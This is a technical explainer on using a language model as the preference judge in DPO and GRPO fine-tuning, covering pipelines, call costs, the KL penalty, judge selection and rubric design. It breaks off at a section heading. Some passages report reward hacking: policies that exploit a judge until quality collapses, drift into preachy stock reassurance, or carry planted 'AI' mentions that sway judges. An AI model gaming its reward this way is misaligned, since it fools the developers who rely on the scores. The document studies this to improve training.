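# Using a Language Model as the Preference Judge in Fine-Tuning: Choosing the Judge and Setting the Scaling Parameters

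## How a judge's preferences become a training signal

A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting the next word in a large body of text. Prediction alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then move on to preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between answers. Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

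Human annotators used to supply these comparisons, but since 2022 they have increasingly come from a second language model, called the judge. The model that learns from the judge's verdicts is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and means a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are the words of its answer.

### One prompt through the pipeline

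For example, the policy generates two answers to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?", which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Answer 1 explains in three sentences how the starch in the crumb recrystallizes, while answer 2 states at greater length that the bread simply dries out.

The developer puts the prompt and both answers into a template and sends it to the judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) used a template that opens with instructions, sometimes adds worked examples, presents the two answers and ends with the words "Preferred Response=". The judge's next word should then be "1" or "2". The judge's probabilities for those two words give the verdict, which might be 0.6 for answer 1 and 0.4 for answer 2. A developer can keep those probabilities as a soft label or round them to a plain win for answer 1.

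The prompt, answers and verdict form a preference pair. Training on the pair adjusts the policy's weights to make answer 1 more probable and answer 2 less probable, relative to the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. Training uses only which answer the judge preferred, not the judge's reasons. A single pair changes the policy very little, but over a hundred thousand pairs, whatever tends to separate preferred answers from rejected ones becomes more common in the policy's writing, whether that is accuracy or mere length.

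### Where the judge does its work, and what it costs

In the simplest arrangement, all the judging happens before training. The developer samples answers to a set of prompts, has the judge compare them, and stores the pairs. The developer then trains the policy on the stored pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. Each comparison takes one judge call, or two if the judge sees the answers in both orders, which Lee and colleagues did because judges tend to favor one position. The developer can reuse the pairs for a second policy, or for ten runs with different settings, without calling the judge again.

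A stored set of pairs can also train a reward model, which assigns a numerical score to a single answer. The reward model then replaces the judge during reinforcement learning. Labeling takes the same work as before, and the developer must train an additional model, but reinforcement learning needs no further judge calls, however many answers the policy writes. The drawback is that the reward model becomes stale, because it learned from the early policy's answers and must score answers that look less and less like them as training proceeds.

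In the remaining arrangement, the judge works during training, on answers that the policy has just written. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers at each step and the judge picks one. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, traces this procedure to Guo and colleagues' Online AI Feedback of the same year. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and the method compares their rewards. The judge can score each answer alone or compare it with a fixed "anchor" answer, and either option takes one call per answer. It can also compare the answers with one another, which takes n(n−1)/2 calls for n answers. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using models in this way, limits its groups to four answers, so each group needs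 six calls instead of the 28 that eight answers would need.

The table counts judge calls for 10,000 prompts, each with one pair or one group of eight answers. These counts are for showing the judge each comparison in one order; showing both orders doubles the number of comparison calls.

| Arrangement | Calls per prompt | Calls for 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs for DPO | 1, before training | 10,000 |
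| Stored pairs for a reward model | 1, before training | 10,000 |
| Online DPO | 1 on every pass | 10,000 per pass |
| GRPO, answers scored singly or against an anchor | 8 on every pass | 80,000 per pass |
| GRPO, answers compared with one another | 28 on every pass | 280,000 per pass |

Training even a small policy can require many verdicts from the judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports GRPO runs on a model of 3 billion parameters, with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, 128 answers per batch and 1,000 training steps. If each step uses one fresh batch, a single run needs 128,000 verdicts, and the study has 41 experimental conditions. Changing the judge or the reward scale means collecting the verdicts again, which is a good reason to settle such choices on small runs first.

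### From verdicts to scores

A judge that compares answers says which is better, whereas a reward model must say how good each one is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

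$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores until these probabilities fit the judge's verdicts as closely as possible.

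The assumption of a single hidden score is strong. It rules out a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it combines accuracy, tone and safety into one number. The assumption can still work well in practice. The company Reflection had people rate chat answers on nine attributes and found one dominant factor, which correlated at 0.95 with their overall preferences (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

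### The objective that the methods share

Once answers have scores, the developer could simply train the policy to score as high as possible. Standard practice adds a brake. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, the policy π should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

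The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts drawn from the training set. The second term is based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref. To estimate the divergence, one samples answers from the policy and averages the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows fastest when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give.

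The coefficient β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy that gives the good answer 90% of the time gains 0.4 in expected reward, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, far less than the gain, so the shift is worthwhile. At β = 2 the penalty is about 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the policy does better to stay closer to the reference model.

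Training penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model because the score is only a stand-in for quality. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since an unrestrained policy might settle on one high-scoring answer. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a policy slides into incoherent text because that text exploits a flaw in the reward.

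### DPO and GRPO

DPO pursues this objective without a reward model and without sampling new answers. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective's exact solution, which lets the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward. For any answer y to a prompt x, let h(y) be its log-ratio, the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the rejected one, the loss is

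$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with β times a log-ratio in the place of each score. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin between the log-ratios is log 4, about 1.39. With β = 0.1 the loss falls only to about 0.63, and the pair goes on pushing the policy in the same direction. Pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round push hardest.

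In the objective, β multiplies a penalty, while in the DPO loss it scales the margin and practitioners often call it a temperature. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses that word for β's effect on the ideal policy, where it controls how strongly the reward influences the policy.

GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning that DPO avoids, but makes it cheaper. Older methods such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) train an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, so that the policy can learn from whatever exceeds the prediction. The critic is typically as large as the policy itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes. GRPO, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project, drops the critic and takes its baseline from the group. For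 answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. It also caps how much any one update can gain from changing an answer's probability. The standard version subtracts β times the KL divergence in the loss.

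Suppose a judge scores four answers 5, 4, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Rescaled from 0 to 1, as in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation is about 0.18, so the best answer has an advantage of +1.4, the worst has −1.4, and the middle two have 0. If the judge had given all four answers a 4, the policy would have learned nothing from the group, a point that *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) makes explicitly. A judge that gives nearly every answer the same score therefore wastes most of its calls.

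Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between scores. With scores of 5, 5, 5 and 4, the last answer receives an advantage of −1.7, which is further from zero than that of the worst answer in the more varied group. If the judge gave the 4 by mistake, the formula magnifies that mistake. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of its open models, omits this step because dividing gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards barely vary.

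### From Constitutional AI to current practice

The idea of training on a model's preferences goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which aimed to make an assistant harmless without making it evasive or using human labels for harm. The judge saw two answers to a provocative prompt, along with one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful answer. This produced 182,831 comparisons, one per prompt. The team combined them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. Because a reward model can score new answers without further comparisons, the reinforcement learning stage could add about 965,000 model-written prompts that had no labeled comparisons.

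Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant much less harmful than assistants trained on human feedback alone. But too much training made it preachy, and it began to answer hostile prompts with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This was an early case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

Bai and colleagues had mixed human and model labels, so their results did not show how well model labels work alone. To test this, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one policy on human preferences and another on a judge's, then asked people to choose between the results. On summarization, people preferred the judge-trained policy to the supervised baseline 71% of the time and the human-trained policy to the same baseline 73% of the time. When the two policies were compared directly, people chose each about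 equally often. On harmlessness, the judge-trained policy did better, with 88% of its answers harmless against 76% for the human-trained policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that the judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They also tried replacing the reward model with the judge, which scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy that had learned from the same small judge through a reward model. The evidence covers three tasks and one family of models, but it suggested that a judge could replace annotators for ordinary preference data.

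*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gave open developers the preference data they needed. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts and collected answers to each from four models, drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each set of four scored answers yields up to six pairs, and the dataset contains 340,025 pairs in total. Cui and colleagues used it to train a reward model, and others, including the developers of Olmo, adopted the recipe for DPO.

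*Olmo 3* shows how that recipe has changed. The preference data for its instruction-following models comprise about 260,000 pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which analyzes the pipeline, a GPT judge labeled 125,000 of them before training. Another 125,000 involve no judge. A large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations. In the reinforcement learning that follows, programs check the answers on mathematics, code and precise instructions, while a judge, Qwen3 32B, scores general chat from 0 to 1 during training. Chat makes up about a fifth of the prompts in the reinforcement learning mix for the reasoning models.

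Reflection uses live judging to train Beam, its 501-billion-parameter model, for conversational quality. The judge compares each new answer with a fixed anchor answer and places it on a five-level scale from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored", and GRPO uses the level as the reward. Every two weeks, human annotators label answers from the latest versions of the policy, and the developers recalibrate their judges against those labels. They also subtract a penalty for length, because the judge favored longer answers. With their first recipe, quality on held-out prompts peaked early and then collapsed as the policy learned to exploit the judge.

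The developer first chooses the judge. Picking a larger or newer one may not be enough to improve results. When the Olmo team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and refreshed the pool of models that wrote the answers, results got worse until the team made sure that each pair contained a clearly weaker answer. The developer then decides whether to record the verdicts as wins and losses, probabilities or scores, which matters because the training method uses only that record. The last choice is β, which cannot be zero in DPO because the loss would then be the same for every policy. GRPO does allow zero, and papers differ on whether to use it. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* sets β to 0.04, whereas *Olmo 3* and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) drop the penalty that β scales.

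## Choosing a judge to label a fixed dataset

A developer who labels a fixed dataset chooses the judge once, and that choice affects every policy later trained on the labels. Choosing the judge whose labels are most often right requires knowing what makes a label right, and it assumes that better labels produce a better policy. The experiments only partly support that assumption.

### What the labels are for

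*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators' judgments can play. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to decide. A label is right if the designers would have given it, and they can overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, evidence, annotators tell the designers something they may not know, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. In the third, authority, annotators' choices count because the annotators are a representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to follow those choices.

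Coyne writes about human annotators, but the distinction is also useful for model judges, which are best suited to extension. The designers write their criteria into the prompt, compare the model's verdicts with their own, and revise the prompt where the two differ. Constitutional AI used its written principles in roughly this way.

A model can also supply evidence, within the limits of its knowledge. Coyne says annotators can be informative about a community's views either by being good at detecting what other people think or by belonging to a representative pool. A model can detect what others think, but it cannot belong to a representative pool, for the same reason that it cannot hold authority. A developer who runs a judge under a thousand invented personas gets at best a forecast of how people would vote, without having consulted any people.

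The role determines which human labels the developer should test the judge against. For house style, the standard is the designers' own labels. For medical accuracy, it is doctors' labels, and for public standards of offensiveness, it is labels from a representative sample of the public, with disagreements left in. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a role for each, so a developer might have a model judge instruction-following and leave politically contested questions to people. Most of the experiments below use crowdworkers' preferences as the standard, which treats labels as evidence of what ordinary people like.

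### What the comparisons of judges found

Larger judges agree with people more often. Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of summaries, using only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident. The largest model matched the human label 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%, while guessing would give 50%. Human annotators agree with one another on an estimated 73% to 77% of pairs in the full dataset, so the largest model agreed with people about as often as people agree with each other. The smallest model did worse partly because it often chose whichever summary was in a particular position.

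The policies differed much less than the labels they were trained on. The policy trained on the largest judge's labels beat the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and the one trained on the smallest judge's labels beat it 68% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. After Lee and colleagues corrected for length, each policy won 59% of its comparisons.

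*Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier report from the project behind *Olmo 3*, compared five judges. Each judge rated the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the team trained one DPO policy on each judge's labels. The table gives the average over twelve evaluations and the scores on IFEval and AlpacaEval, two of the evaluations on which the policies differed most. IFEval uses programs to check whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval uses a model to compare chat answers.

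| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The best and worst averages are 0.7 points apart. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) treats differences below 0.8 points as noise on its own average of four benchmarks. Its policies started from a Tulu 3 model, so that threshold is a reasonable but rough guide here. The 70B Llama judge may really have been worse for chat, but the ranking of the other four means little. The Tulu team chose GPT-4o largely because it was easy to use, cheap per request and fast in batches. The comparison shows that judges of quite different size and price can be nearly interchangeable on ordinary prompts. All five judges are now old, and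 the comparison doesn't measure the absolute quality of current ones.

A much smaller judge can work if it has learned the task. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125M on some of the crowdworker comparisons in a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It then labeled the remaining pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on 60.6% of them. Tao and Li trained one policy on its labels and another on the human labels for the same pairs, then scored both with a separate reward model as the gold judge. At 1.3 billion parameters, the policy trained on the small judge's labels scored 4.84 on average, compared with 4.63 for the policy trained on human labels.

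The small judge, OPT-125M, did about as well as the crowdworkers, averaging 4.81 to their 4.67 over five random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 for each. Judges of 1.3 and 8 billion parameters trained in the same way produced similar policies. GPT-4, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, did somewhat worse than OPT-125M. A developer who already has several thousand human comparisons may therefore gain more from fine-tuning a small judge than from prompting a large one. In one test the small judge was trained on a sixteenth of the data, about 6,000 comparisons, and the resulting policy still came close to the one trained on human labels.

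In *COACT*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) used a newer judge, GPT-5, to check pairs of solutions to mathematics and physics problems. In one setting they gave GPT-5 a correct solution along with each pair, and in the other they did not. Llama 3 8B policies trained on the two sets of verdicts performed about equally well on all three benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5 can solve most grade-school and competition problems itself, so a reference solution adds little. GPT-5 also checked only 300 of the roughly 900 to 1,400 pairs in each round of training. The policy labeled the others itself, by preferring the final answer it had reached most often in eight attempts, and those labels would have diluted any difference between the two settings.

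Lee and colleagues, however, labeled summaries twice with the same large judge, once with a basic prompt that gave 76.1% agreement with people and once with a more detailed prompt that gave 78.0%. People preferred the policy trained on the second set of labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. The two-point gain in agreement thus mattered at least as much here as the fifteen-point loss between the largest and smallest judges. The reward models' accuracy was a misleading guide to this result, since the one trained on the less accurate labels scored higher on held-out human comparisons, 77.9% against 74.2%. They trained only one policy for each prompt, so chance may explain some of this. But agreement with people, measured as a single percentage, is evidently a poor predictor of how good the policy will be.

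### Why a less accurate judge can train an equally good policy

Judges disagree mostly about pairs that hardly matter. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's rankings of four answers to each prompt with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.48 with Gemini and 0.51 with Claude. If there were no ties, GPT-4.1 ordered about three quarters of all pairs the same way as each of the other two judges.

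The judges agreed far more often at the extremes. The researchers had trained the policy so that its good answers kept mentioning "AI" while its bad answers, which were unhelpful or harmful, did not. When GPT-4.1 ranked a good answer of this kind at the top and a bad one at the bottom, Gemini agreed 99.8% of the time and Claude 99.4%. Ordinary data will not show such high agreement, because the researchers created this gap in quality deliberately. Still, a developer who builds each pair from the best and worst of four answers discards many of the comparisons that the choice of judge would have affected.

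Tao and Li's small judge also made its mistakes on pairs whose answers were close in quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Where it agreed with the crowdworkers, the gold judge scored the preferred answer 2.27 points above the rejected one on average. Where it disagreed with them, the gold judge scored the small judge's choice only 0.36 points below the crowdworkers' choice on average, and preferred it in 44% of cases. The disputed pairs were also hard for GPT-4. When Tao and Li asked it for ten verdicts on each pair, its majority verdict accounted for 66% of the votes on the disputed pairs and 84% on the others.

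As a control for this explanation, they also reversed 39.4% of the human labels at random, which produced a dataset with exactly the small judge's rate of agreement. The policy's score dropped from 4.84 to 3.91. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore produce policies of quite different quality, depending on which pairs they get wrong.

Random errors do damage, but more data can make up for them. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of everything else about the pair. The correct labels push the policy one way and the wrong ones push it back, which leaves a fraction 1 − 2ε of the original signal. Xu and colleagues show for DPO that N such pairs carry at most as much information as

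$$N_{\text{eff}} = N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

pairs with clean labels. If every disagreement between the PaLM 2 judges and the human annotators were a random error, 100,000 labeled pairs would be worth at most about 31,000 clean ones from the largest judge, 23,000 from the middle one and 6,500 from the smallest.

That is a fivefold difference, but it may not affect the policy if training on 6,500 clean pairs already achieves most of the improvement possible with the dataset. DPO can saturate this early. Melikidze and colleagues found that training on 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs produced better policies than training on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. The reward models of Lee and colleagues also show that some labeling errors average out. The largest and smallest judges were 15 points apart in accuracy, while the reward models trained on their labels were 8 points apart on held-out human comparisons.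 Neither effect corrects errors that follow a pattern. If a judge favors long answers, training on more pairs only strengthens that preference in the policy.

The answers in the pairs can matter more than the judge. Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open models answer the UltraFeedback prompts and used the same judge throughout, changing only the rule for picking two of the 30 answers to each prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and a separate reward model on each resulting dataset. The table shows the gains over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Scores run from 0 to 1.

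| Rule for picking the pair | DPO policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The pair whose outcome is most uncertain | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The best and worst of all 30, by the judge's scores | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| One answer with high predicted quality, one with low | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| A large model's answer over a small model's, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

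The policies' gains differ by 12 points, compared with 0.7 points between the five judges in *Tulu 3*. The two comparisons use different benchmarks, and much of the 12-point difference comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score depends on another model's preferences. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the gains range only from 1.1 to 5.5 points. Even so, the rule for picking pairs made a clear difference with the judge held fixed.

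The last row of the table follows Geng and colleagues (2025), whose *Delta Learning Hypothesis* is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Melikidze and colleagues applied the idea by always preferring Qwen 3 32B's answer to Qwen 3 0.6B's. An older result in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) fits the hypothesis. Policies trained on 10,000 pairs from weak, middling or strong models had average scores of 57.5, 58.1 and 57.3, respectively, so stronger answers did not help by themselves.

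If a rule based only on model size can match the best labels, the judge added little in those experiments beyond telling good answers from bad. But as the table shows, the same pairs produced a worse reward model than randomly chosen pairs did. They also lost much of their advantage when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO. The researchers suggest that the pairs lack variety because they always contrast the same two models. A developer still needs a judge for qualities that don't reliably improve with model size, such as adherence to a company's preferred tone or refusal policy.

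Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback*, raise a different doubt about how much the judge contributes. Developers often had a policy imitate GPT-3.5's answers and then trained it on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma and colleagues instead had the policy imitate GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, and it outperformed the policies trained with a judge. Some of the improvement credited to AI feedback came from GPT-4 being a stronger teacher than GPT-3.5. Imitation also contributed to Tao and Li's results. Their policies first imitated the answers that the judge preferred, and without that step, the policy trained on the small judge's labels scored 3.83 instead of 4.84.

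Label errors can still do harm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) checked several public preference datasets with an independent reward model and found that many labels disagreed with the model's scores. Dropping those pairs improved DPO policies built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on almost all benchmarks. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had often given both answers the same score, so some of the dropped pairs were probably near-ties and others mislabeled. The experiment does not separate the two, but a developer can use the filter without knowing which kind it is removing.

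### Panels of judges

A majority vote among several judges can correct some of a single judge's errors, but the gain is limited because real judges share mistakes. If three judges each label 78% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 88% of the time, and with fifteen such judges it is right 99% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead fall on pairs that every judge gets wrong, three judges reach only 85%, and no panel of any size can exceed 89%.

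Polling one judge repeatedly makes the least useful panel. Lee and colleagues had their largest judge write 16 rationales for each pair and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the randomness of the rationales. Repeated sampling didn't remove the judge's blind spots, and the sampled reasoning was probably worse.

Judges from different companies are a better choice, but they are less independent than the same number of people. Hahm and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to pick the best and worst of four answers to 1,000 prompts. When only one answer in a resulting pair had the telltale mentions of "AI", the crowdworkers chose the other answer 3.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 0.3% of the time. The other two models, as noted above, almost never departed from GPT-4.1 on its clearest pairs. The models were more uniform than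 people in this test, although it was narrow and used artificial data. A unanimous panel of models therefore deserves less confidence than a unanimous panel of human annotators.

Liu and colleagues (2025) used a panel on a large scale for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models, combining human annotation with the aggregated judgments of a group of strong language models. Xu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computing. The objection is reasonable, since three judges need three times as many calls as one. For DPO on ordinary chat data, single judges differ only slightly, so there is little reason to make the extra calls.

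A second judge is probably more useful for filtering labels than for voting on them. The developer labels everything with one judge, checks the labels with a cheaper judge from another family, and either drops the pairs on which the judges disagree or sends them to people. This is close to what *When Data is the Algorithm* did with its reward model. Dropping disputed pairs makes sense when the labels extend the designers' views or give evidence about facts, because disagreement is then mostly noise. When the labels concern a community's standards, disagreement among people is part of what the developer wants to measure, and disagreement among models is not a substitute for it.

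### A procedure for choosing

The shortlist can be short, but it should include the strongest judge the developer can afford for the whole dataset, a cheaper one, and one from a different family. If several thousand human comparisons are available, it should also include a small fine-tuned judge. For tasks with correct answers, the developer should first check that each candidate can solve the problems it will judge. It also helps to keep one strong, unrelated model off the list to evaluate the finished policy.

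Each candidate then labels the same few hundred pairs of answers, drawn from those that will go into the dataset. People qualified for the purpose label them too, ideally two per pair, so that the developer can measure how often they agree with each other. With 400 pairs, a measured accuracy of 78% has a margin of error of about four points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a judge like the smallest PaLM 2, but not to distinguish 78% from 76%.

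Because the candidates label the same pairs, the developer can learn more by comparing two judges only on the pairs they label differently. Suppose they differ on 60 of the 400, and the first judge is right on 38 and the second on 22. Their overall accuracies are only four points apart, but if the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in nineteen.

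The developer should sort each judge's errors before comparing totals. Tao and Li's control experiment suggests separating mistakes on close pairs from mistakes on clear ones, and treating the clear ones as much more serious. A judge with 76% accuracy that errs only on close pairs may be a better choice than one with 78% that sometimes prefers a confident falsehood to a correct answer. Among the clear mistakes, the developer should check whether the judge tended to choose the longer answer, the first one shown, the one with more formatting or the one that agreed with the user, because such errors will not average out, however large the dataset.

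The developer tests the remaining candidate judges in pilot runs. Each judge labels the same 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, and the developer trains a small policy on each set of labels at least twice, with different random seeds. The developer also trains policies on two baseline sets of labels, which take almost no compute to produce. One marks the longer answer in each pair as preferred, and the other marks the larger model's answer. If a judge's policy does no better than these baselines, its labels add little beyond what length or model size would provide. The pilots should try more than one value of β for each judge, since a single value may suit one judge's labels better than another's.

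If policies trained with two different judges differ no more than policies from two runs with the same judge, the developer can use the cheaper judge and spend the savings on new prompts. The Tulu 3 team found that policies improved as the number of different prompts grew, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not help. With UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, training on 383,000 pairs produced a policy about as good as training on one pair per prompt.

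## Prompting the judge and recording its verdicts

After choosing a judge, the developer decides what to ask it and what to record from its reply. Lee and colleagues' comparison of two prompts suggests that these decisions can matter as much as the choice of judge. The decisions also constrain each other. For example, if the developer asks the judge to explain itself before answering, its probabilities are no longer usable.

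### Comparing answers or scoring them one at a time

In *The Fellowship of the LLMs*, Arif, Farid and colleagues (2024) tried three formats with six judges. The judge picked the better answer, scored all the answers out of 10 in one conversation, or scored each answer out of 10 in a separate conversation. The table shows each judge's agreement with human annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

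| Judge | Picks the better answer | Scores answers together | Scores answers separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.372 | 0.382 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.254 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.305 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.233 | 0.266 | 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.265 | 0.240 | 0.181 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.226 | 0.254 | 0.170 |

Scoring each answer separately came last for all six judges. Arif and colleagues suggest that a judge that sees one answer at a time has to reset its scale for each one. The length of the scale hardly mattered for GPT-4o. When it scored answers together, its kappa was 0.393 for scores out of 5, 0.382 for scores out of 10 and 0.401 for scores out of 100. These judges are now old, and newer ones may score more consistently.

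For stored pairs, scoring both answers together is a sensible default, because one call gives both a winner and a margin. In GRPO, separate scoring is attractive despite its lower accuracy, because it needs only one call per answer. A good rubric can partly make up for the lack of a direct comparison by giving the judge a fixed standard for scoring each answer.

### Writing the rubric

More detailed instructions help only on some tasks. Lee and colleagues' basic prompt asked which answer was better. For summaries, a longer version that defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality raised agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4%. Detailed instructions raised agreement by 0.7 points on harmlessness but lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. Worked examples also had mixed effects. Adding two of them to the basic prompt raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1% but lowered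 it slightly on summaries. With eight examples and the detailed instructions, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues also tried ten different single examples for summaries, and none beat the prompt without examples.

A list of criteria still leaves much to the judge's discretion. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers on 21 principles, one principle at a time, with the option of no preference. The principles may agree, conflict or all yield no preference, and they settle the verdict only when they agree. Suppose a user says they are tired. One answer lists possible illnesses, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third offers reassurance. Accuracy, referral to experts and the reduction of anxiety are all reasonable principles, and each favors a different answer.

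Annotators sometimes choose against the principles even when the principles agree on which answer is better. On one harmlessness dataset, the original human labels did so in 28.9% of these cases, DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% and GPT-4o in 0.65%. GPT-4o had an advantage because it had also decided which answer each principle favored, and the human annotators had never seen these 21 principles. Still, the analysis suggests that a rubric would benefit from a rule for what to do when two criteria conflict.

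One such rule is a weight for each criterion. With K criteria, weights w₁ to w_K, and z_k equal to 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if it does not, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k z_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Faults such as a false medical claim get negative weights. An answer that meets every desirable criterion and has no listed fault scores 1.

The order of the criteria can also affect the verdict. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a 2026 paper on scoring with rubrics, found that reordering the criteria changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Even GPT-OSS-120B, which showed the least bias on average, changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts. Shuffling the criteria for each call prevents any one order from favoring the same kind of answer throughout the dataset.

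### True or false, or a rating from 0 to 10

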